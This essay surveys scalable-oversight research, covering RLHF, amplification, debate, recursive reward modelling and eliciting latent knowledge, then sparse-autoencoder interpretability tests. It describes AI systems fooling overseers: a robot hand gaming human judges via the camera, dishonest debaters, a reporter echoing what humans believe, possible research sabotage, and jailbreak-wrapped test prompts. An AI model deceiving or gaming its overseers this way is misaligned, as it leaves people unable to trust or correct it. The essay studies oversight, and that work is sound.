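Two of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, later worked together at OpenAI on aligning the deep learning systems that people were already building. There they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train chatbots. They knew from the start that RLHF falls short when people can't tell a good result from a bad one. In 2018 they and others proposed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling to address this. None of these works reliably yet, and by 2026 researchers disagreed about whether the field had abandoned them.

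### Training a system on people's preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, which is a number its designers arrange for it to receive. Choosing the reward is easy in a game with a score, but much harder for a robot that has to scramble an egg, because nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards good scrambled eggs and nothing else.

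*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a model of what people like. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent, such as a simulated robot, and picked the clip they preferred. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to collect as much predicted reward as it could. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour.

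The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, this comes to about 73%. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training moves the two totals closer together. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

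Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, and most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which none of them could have demonstrated or described in a formula.

The same method works on language models if people compare written answers instead of clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. People still argue about whether this was progress in alignment or only in making AI more useful.

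The weakness had already shown up in 2017, when OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was grasping the object, and the people judging the clips rewarded it. Someone eventually noticed, but nobody may notice a similar failure in a thousand pages of computer code or an economic policy whose effects will take ten years to appear.

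### Amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which alternates between two steps. First, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. Then the next model learns to give the same answer directly, without the person or the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, adds a check in which the person and the copies inspect the model as it changes.

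Suppose a city must choose between two public transport designs. A person who picks one unaided may choose badly, and it could take a decade to find out which was better. With amplification, the person asks one copy of the model which design is more useful, another which costs less, and another what could go wrong with each. The copy comparing costs answers better if it has already learned from cases where a person split that question into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person then weighs the answers and makes value judgements, such as how much it matters if a few people have a long commute. The next model learns from the final decision and can later help with harder questions.

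Even if a person working with ten copies of a model does only slightly better than one copy alone, the next model still has something better than the current one to imitate. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the final model would act roughly like an enormous team of copies of the original person.

They tested the method on five artificial problems. In one of them, 64 numbers each point to another number, and the question is where you end up after following a given number of pointers. The person (a simple program standing in for one) can look up single pointers, and so can follow two in a row. Once the model has learned to do this, the person can ask it for two steps and then two more to get four. The next model learns four steps, and the one after that learns eight. After five rounds the model can follow 32 pointers, although the person has never done anything harder than combine two answers.

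Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

The main result was that training is stable even though nobody supplies the right answers. But splitting these problems was trivial, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Errors could also build up. In the pointer example, if the model gets two steps right 99% of the time and each round combines two answers from the previous round, its accuracy could fall to 98% at 4 steps, 96% at 8, 92% at 16 and 85% at 32, unless something catches the errors.

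Eliezer Yudkowsky made a deeper objection in "Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal" (2018). He argued that a large team may understand something that none of its members understands, in which case the members' good intentions do not guarantee that the team will behave well. *What just happened?* broadly agrees and holds that the proposal hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact. Christiano argued that the person keeps control of how the answers are combined. The pointer experiment could not settle this, because a program that follows pointers has no intentions that could go wrong.

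### Splitting questions among people

A nonprofit called Ought tested whether people could split up real questions. The tests needed no AI, because people could play the part of the copies. Christiano donated to Ought and called it one of the most promising projects in AI alignment.

Ought started by having participants break a task into parts, pass the parts to others and put the results together. Ought found that any interesting task needed an extremely large number of parts. From March 2019 it asked participants to split up the *evaluation* of an answer instead, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

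Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new experiments. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers, one honest and one intended to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and a different judge, under the same limits, had to decide which expert had answered each one honestly.

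Even the evaluations grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought had also hoped that good ways of questioning the experts would emerge as people played, but participants mostly found tricks specific to this game. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) then tried something simpler. Staff wrote claims about 51 of Roger Ebert's film reviews. About half the claims were true, and staff built an argument for every claim, true or false. At depth 1 the argument consisted of quotes from the review. At depth 2 it consisted of smaller claims, each supported by quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each participant saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

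| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotes (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, so that few false claims would get through. The first row gives some idea of how much this inflated the results, because participants there saw only the claim and were just guessing. Two other plausible settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55% at depth 2. The data also couldn't show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. This comparison mattered most for amplification, which depends on more levels of splitting giving better answers.

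At least four participants judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments more likely to be rejected, even when they are sound. If judges wrongly reject 10% of valid steps, a sound four-step argument passes 66% of the time, and a sound forty-step argument passes less than 2% of the time.

Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. Quotes from a review called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit, but the full review made it clear that they were adults. The expert on the other side could answer only with short quotes, and no short quote showed that they were adults.

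Ought called its method "brittle" in its current form and listed improvements it wanted to make. It later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant, which became a separate company in 2023. OpenAI's "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) made the most direct use of task-splitting in training. Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the book judged about 5% of the final summaries to be as good as an average one written by a person. Amplification produced something that worked here, but only on a task that is easy to see how to split.

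### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 work who was then at DeepMind, favoured an approach that kept the reward model. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), people would first train an assistant on a task they could judge, then use it to help them judge a harder task, and repeat this with increasingly hard tasks. For example, to train a system to write a fantasy novel, people would judge its work with the help of assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how each character develops, all of which are easier than writing the novel.

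The proposal assumes that it is easier to evaluate results than to produce them. Computer scientists have good reason to believe this about many mathematical problems. It can take a very long time to find a route that visits every city on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. The proposal's other main example is a system that writes research papers, with an assistant to review them. The proposal cites peer review as evidence that judging research is often much easier than doing it. Peer review is less work, but the disagreements between the NeurIPS committees make it a poor example.

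The 2018 proposal left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would cause bigger mistakes in the next system. Nobody has yet built a long enough chain of assistants to find out, but the first step, using a model to help people judge, has become ordinary practice. William Saunders, who had worked at Ought, and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and reported in 2022 that people who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 OpenAI tested a similar model on computer code. Companies also use AI-written criticisms and preferences in training, often in place of people's. They have adopted this part of the 2018 proposals most widely, though usually without calling it amplification or debate. Replacing people, rather than helping them judge, makes it harder to notice when the assistant is wrong.

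### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. Only the winner gets the reward, so the two systems have opposite interests.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer, so Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she gives up and Bali wins. Each debater challenges the other's weakest point, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument instead of considering everything that matters about the two places. If Alice knows that Bob will find the flaw in any bad suggestion, her best strategy is to start with the best destination.

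Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported it with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check an answer that comes with a short proof. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle a much larger class of questions, including any that a computer could answer with modest memory and unlimited time.

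Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob knows the second count is wrong, so he asks her to divide that half. She says one in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob picks 13–16, and she says one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. He picks 15–16, and she has to say which of the two is prime. If she says 15, the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has checked four small sums and one number. A debate over a false count of the primes up to a million would take only about twenty rounds.

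The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest program counted as the winner only if it beat all nine possible lies about a picture.

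The liar had to choose its lie in advance. When it could change its story during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels containing ink, which meant an honest debater could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Ought's experts had the same difficulty about a year later, when they had to use quotes to show that something was missing from a review.

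Irving and colleagues also listed doubts of their own, including that a judge might never accept a true answer that seemed wrong at first, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Leike questioned the central claim in his proposal the same year. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled debates mathematically and pointed out that a debater who would otherwise lose has an incentive to confuse the judge or stall.

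### Arguments that nobody can check

People trying to make debate work found the most serious problem. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, described it with Christiano in "Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem" (December 2020). A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains an error, without either debater knowing where the error is.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, so Bob can be sure that this one isn't. Alice says that it is. She divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that there is no factor in the first range, none in the second, and so on. At least one of her claims is false, but to say which one Bob would have to find a factor, and for a number of this size nobody may be able to do that. If there is only one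 range with a factor in it and he guesses, he will be wrong 99 times in 100. It doesn't help to question Alice, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. (The judge could run the fast test in this case, but most questions don't have one.)

The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because many true conclusions also need long arguments. An opponent will find no flaws in those arguments because they have none.

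The 2018 theorem was still correct, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know which half of Alice's count was wrong. Real debaters have limits and might not know. An assessor in 2018 could have read the assumption in the proof, but nobody clearly explained how much depended on it until two and a half years later, after experiments with human debaters.

In "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In their version, the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. This didn't fully deal with arguments that split into many smaller claims, as Alice's does. The same researchers proposed a way to handle them in "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" (2025). Bob gives a probability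 for each of Alice's smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

Their guarantee holds only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Alice's argument about the factors is unstable, because if each of her hundred claims is only 99% likely, her conclusion may well be false. She would therefore lose the debate, as she should. But an honest debater whose true conclusion depends on an equally unstable argument would also have trouble winning. It is unknown how many important questions depend on such arguments.

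### Debates between language models

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words. By 2023 they could, and researchers tested debate on difficult questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, but the judge had not read it. The 2018 paper had suggested this approach, using an AI that knows more than the judge in place of one that thinks better.

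Earlier results with people had been mixed. When researchers showed readers a prepared argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, with no exchange between the two sides, the arguments did not help. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges of full debates between people were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

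Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters in "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers". Human judges chose the right answer out of two 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. The central claim of 2018 predicts this result, but it could easily have turned out otherwise, because persuasiveness might have helped dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

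In "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs", Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

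Kenton's results are probably the better guide to what debate can do for very capable systems. When a judge hasn't read a story, a debater can supply the missing facts in a quote that the judge can check, but a quote won't help a judge who can't follow a mathematical argument. The tasks with hidden texts were convenient experiments, but they may have tested the easier part of the problem.

A 2025 study addressed another doubt from 2018, whether people can change their minds about things they care about. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with strong views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it after either a debate between AI systems or advice from a single one. Compared with a single adviser, debate improved accuracy by about 10 points overall, but by less than 5 for people sceptical of mainstream views, who started furthest from the truth. So people can change their minds,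 as Irving and colleagues had hoped.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied chains in which each model supervises the next, somewhat stronger one. They measured how well models of different strengths did in four oversight games and estimated how often a chain would succeed when the strongest system was 400 points above the first supervisor on a scale like chess ratings. The estimates were 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. Debate did best by far, but it would still fail about half the time, so it isn't much of a safeguard on its own.

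Some researchers are now working out what else debate would need. "An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate" (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving had moved, considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research. Its argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system will stay honest once it is in use, and the company can tolerate some errors. The 2018 paper was mainly about the second claim. Debate has therefore become one part of a larger argument for safety, a narrower role than its inventors first described.

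### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", about a problem that debate and amplification were both meant to solve. The problem is how supervisors can get an AI system to report information that it has and they lack.

Their example is a diamond in a vault run by an AI system. People watch the diamond through a camera. A thief could steal it and put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and the people would see nothing wrong. The AI predicts what will happen in the vault, so it may well know that the diamond has gone. Its supervisors want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that uses what the AI knows to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

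Christiano and his co-authors worked by alternating between two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible situation in which the training would go as planned but the reporter would still give false answers, and the builder has to change the proposal.

The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. It would answer every training question correctly, because people are right in those cases, but it would also say the diamond was safe when a thief had fooled the camera.

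The builder might then reward simpler reporters, hoping that reporting what the AI knows is simpler than imitating a person. But the AI may understand the world in terms so unlike ours that translating its knowledge is the more complicated job. Or the builder might use AI assistants to help people understand more, much as amplification would. The breaker answers that training might find ways of predicting the world that people can't work out even with this help, so the AI would still sometimes know things they didn't.

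The breaker only has to show that any of this could happen, so a proposal can fail in an afternoon, years before anyone builds the system it is for. In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for new proposals, received 197 and awarded $274,000, mostly to people whose ideas it had not already found. Some of them had little or no record in the field, so the method also gave newcomers a way to show what they could do.

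The method can reject a proposal that fails in one imaginable case but might have worked in the real one. A breaker who asked what moved the continents would have rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. The method is also much better at rejecting ideas than approving them, since a proposal can survive only because the breaker didn't think of a case where it fails. No proposal for the full problem has survived. Nate Soares included work on this problem in a 2022 essay about plans that he thought missed the hard part of alignment.

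Christiano's centre went on to study how to give formal explanations of what a neural network does, partly so that it could detect when a network reached its usual answer for an unusual reason, such as a picture in front of the camera. Others looked for hidden knowledge in existing models. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched a language model's internal activity for a pattern that, like truth, can't hold for both a statement and its negation. The patterns they found answered questions about 4 percentage points more accurately, on average, than the model's own answers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) then showed that many other patterns meet the same condition and that the method tends to find the most prominent one, which is experimental evidence for the breaker's objection.

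### Were these ideas abandoned?

Amplification and debate were once among the best-known plans in the field. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a draft from his internship at DeepMind, Nanda picked them as two of the three most prominent agendas for building safe AI. He also wrote that none of the agendas was close to a complete plan. He never finished the draft and has since marked it "extremely out of date".

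*What just happened?* gives one explanation of what went wrong. It describes the three 2018 proposals as probably equivalent, and argues that their inventors' engineering work went into RLHF and had little to do with the proposals. This is partly right, since RLHF took much more effort. But Wu's book summaries and the models that criticise other models' work came directly from the proposals, and several of the same people worked on them.

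In a 2026 online discussion, someone asked which alignment ideas the field had more or less abandoned. One reply named the idealised version of amplification, in which a person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies. Another participant objected to the inclusion of a scheme closely related to debate, arguing that nobody had abandoned it, or at least no more than amplification or debate, and that the problem was that all such methods are hard to get working. Someone else asked whether "abandoned" meant that people had been right to give up an idea or only that they had stopped working on it.

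The evidence suggests that researchers have not abandoned debate. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety lists it as an active agenda. The review also estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models by training on their outputs, the family of methods that includes RLHF. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a programme of debates between AI systems and warned that other people might mean something different by "debate". Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan uses "amplified oversight" as a general term for methods of this kind. An assessor who searched only for the names used in 2018 would therefore miss some of the work and might also count work that has little in common with the original proposal.

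Amplification is harder to classify. Many AI systems now split a task among several copies of a model and combine the results, and companies train new models on the output of slower, more expensive systems. The 2018 paper describes both steps. But companies do this mainly to improve performance, and usually without the person who was supposed to decide how to split each question and weigh the answers.

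## What happened when an interpretability method met a direct test?

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding out which concepts a neural network is using. Interpretability researchers took them up eagerly after 2023, and within a year and a half several groups had compared them with simpler methods, which did better. Researchers never got such a quick answer about amplification and debate. The result changed what Google DeepMind's interpretability group worked on, but researchers in late 2026 still disagree about how much it settled.

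### From neurons to features

Researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron in a language model to see what happens, which nobody can do with a living brain. But single neurons rarely stand for single things, so this has helped less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

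A likely explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so the patterns rarely interfere with each other.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. Korean text activates only the first neuron, in the pattern (1, 0). An HTTP request activates only the second, in the pattern (0, 1). A citation activates both, in the pattern (0.6, 0.8). If the two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, the text may contain a citation with strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. It may instead contain Korean text with strength 3 and an HTTP request with strength 4. If all three concepts are rare, the citation is the better guess, because it requires only one rare concept to be present instead of two.

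A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that makes this kind of guess. It rewrites the first network's activity $x$ as a sum of "features":

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the pattern of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is (never below zero), and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

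The first term is the error in rebuilding the original activity. The second is a penalty on active features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets its strength. In the example, with $b = 0$ and λ = 0.1, both explanations rebuild the activity perfectly. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the citation and 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the other explanation, so training favours the citation. Training does not label the features. Researchers, or more often a language model, label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

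The example also shows two weaknesses. First, features come out a little too weak. A citation feature of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than one of 5, because the lower penalty outweighs the small error. Later versions of the method corrected this. The second weakness is harder to remove. If the text did contain Korean and an HTTP request, the autoencoder would still activate the citation feature, so its explanation of the activity would be wrong even though it rebuilt that activity almost exactly.

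### The early promise

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activations and focused on a version with 4,096 features. Many of the features made sense to people. For several, the team showed a specific effect on the model's output and found no single neuron that did the same job. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey, independently reached similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

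Bricken and colleagues hoped the method would let people monitor a network for a worrying feature, or change its behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down. Some researchers went further and hoped the features would cover everything a model represents, so that somebody could check the full list for anything dangerous.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in "Scaling Monosemanticity". They extracted millions of features, including some connected with deception, flattery and security flaws in code. When they increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. They cautioned against reading too much into the existence of safety-related features. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders for its openly available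 Gemma 2 models.

Enthusiasm was reasonable, since the method had scaled from a toy model to a commercial one and turning features up and down had visible effects. But researchers had picked out the most striking examples, and nobody could tell how good the whole set of features was because there was no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Bricken and colleagues admitted at the start that they had looked for "quite some time" for a number that would show whether an autoencoder was working and had found nothing satisfactory.

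### Detecting harmful requests

Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind chose a task that had nothing to do with interpretability to get around this. The group reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive AI, they should already make something new possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The task was to tell from a model's internal activity whether a user was asking for something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples.

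Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for checking, and another 3,850 for the final and most important test, which drew its prompts from different sources. Some harmful prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safety training. The training prompts used four jailbreaks, and the final test used two others. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example in a request to count its words.

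They had chosen the task partly because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage on it. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activity, including accidental ones that hold only in the training data. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should pick up the real concept and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Contrary to expectation, the linear probe generalised better than the autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature fit the training data well. A classifier using about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers then trained the autoencoders further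 on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activity, ranking about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with at most one in a thousand for the original probe. On familiar prompts it scored less than 0.002 lower. The autoencoders had apparently lost information that mattered only on unfamiliar prompts.

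The autoencoders had one success, exposing a flaw in the data. When Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, a feature for question marks came near the top, because all the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

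### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison published two months earlier, tested detection and steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. It used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts per comparison, taken from the labels on Gemma Scope's own features. This seemed to favour the autoencoders, which supposedly had a feature for every concept in the test. The competing methods learned each concept from 144 examples written mostly by a language model.

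A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer graded 2, 1 and 1 scored 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and an answer with a zero for any of the three scored zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
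|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training small additions to the model) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means (average activity with the concept minus average without it) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

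Autoencoders were far behind on both tasks, but the methods can't be ranked simply, because the linear probe that beat them at detection was even worse at steering. Choosing a feature with labelled examples instead of relying on its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that the labels caused much of the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that the automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Even the better-chosen features only narrowly beat a method that counts words without looking inside the model.

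Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under difficult conditions such as scarce data, wrong labels and imbalanced classes. Autoencoders sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the best result. Simpler methods could also detect accidental patterns in a dataset, for example by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe. This weakened the one success that Smith and colleagues had reported.

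DeepMind's group then made improving autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stressed that the harmful-request test would not have justified this on its own. Other teams had failed to beat baselines at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and the clear successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of computer code. The method also had known faults. For example, a feature for animals may not activate on dogs because a narrower dog feature activates instead, so an inactive feature doesn't show that a concept is absent. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, but they kept the method as one of their tools.

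### Why the answer came so quickly

DeepMind made its decision about seventeen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The flaw in debate took two and a half years to find, and researchers still disagree about the value of MIRI's mathematics.

The first reason for the speed is that the researchers could agree on a task. People with quite different ideas about interpretability can accept that a prompt is a request for help with a crime and that a classifier should catch it, even if they disagree about what a feature is or whether networks have "true" features.

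The alternative also took little time or money. A linear probe trains quickly on a few thousand examples, and Wu and colleagues could generate the 144 examples for one concept for less than a cent. Ought's task-splitting experiments, by contrast, could occupy a group of people for months, so few groups would have repeated them under different conditions.

Open models mattered just as much. A team at Stanford could test Gemma Scope because DeepMind had released both the models and the autoencoders. Outsiders could not have run the same test on the more famous features of Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic does not release that model's weights. Wu and colleagues tested models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and bigger autoencoders on bigger models might have done better.

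The researchers who ran the tests were also willing to publish disappointing results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that promising results kept vanishing whenever the team tried hard to find a strong baseline, and that this was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" DeepMind had spent a lot on Gemma Scope. Both teams therefore had little reason to rig the comparison against SAEs. The results are less independent than they look, though, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind test and the probing study.

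### What the tests could not show

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had tested the wrong claim, because even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. He also argued that a linear probe used only to classify isn't really interpretability, so if the probe classifies better, that is evidence against the need for interpretability in general rather than against autoencoders in particular.

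A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the sort of thing people need to detect, so a large gap between the two methods is a bad sign whatever the cause. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders had failed to find the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept. If it had none, the autoencoders may have been working properly.

One commenter in the same discussion took this further. Suppose the model has a concept that is close to, but not quite, what people mean by "harmful". A probe trained on people's labels will find the human concept. An autoencoder might find the model's own concept, which would match the labels less well but predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict that behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request. That would have been a fairer test of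 understanding and just as easy to score.

A probe also needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. This is a serious limitation if the worry is that a model has an aim nobody suspects. Several people on both sides thought autoencoders were most promising for discovery, where researchers can use them to find hypotheses and then check these by other means. Marks put more weight on a related use. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, and they removed its gender features by hand, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected cases where no simple trick would work. Another participant doubted such cases would be common, since people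 could put effort into collecting better data.

Success at steering can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an intervention can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. So even if autoencoders had won at steering, that would not have shown that their features explain how the model works.

### Choosing research by practical tests

Nine months after Nanda's group stopped prioritising autoencoders, it drew a general policy from the experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The policy is to start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design something more complex only if these fail. Under this policy, researchers would have tried a linear probe before training thousands of autoencoders.

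The rule assumes, as DeepMind had already done in the harmful-request test, that a method that will eventually be very useful should already be useful for something. Marks agrees that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague, approximate interpretability should be useful already. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rejected this assumption, arguing that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to make such a prediction before they had a theory.

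The objection is a good defence of basic research, but it helps autoencoders only a little, because their supporters claimed they were already useful for purposes including monitoring and control. It is fair to test those claims now. The objection is a much better reason not to apply the same tests to Leo Gao's work on simple circuits, which doesn't promise an early use.

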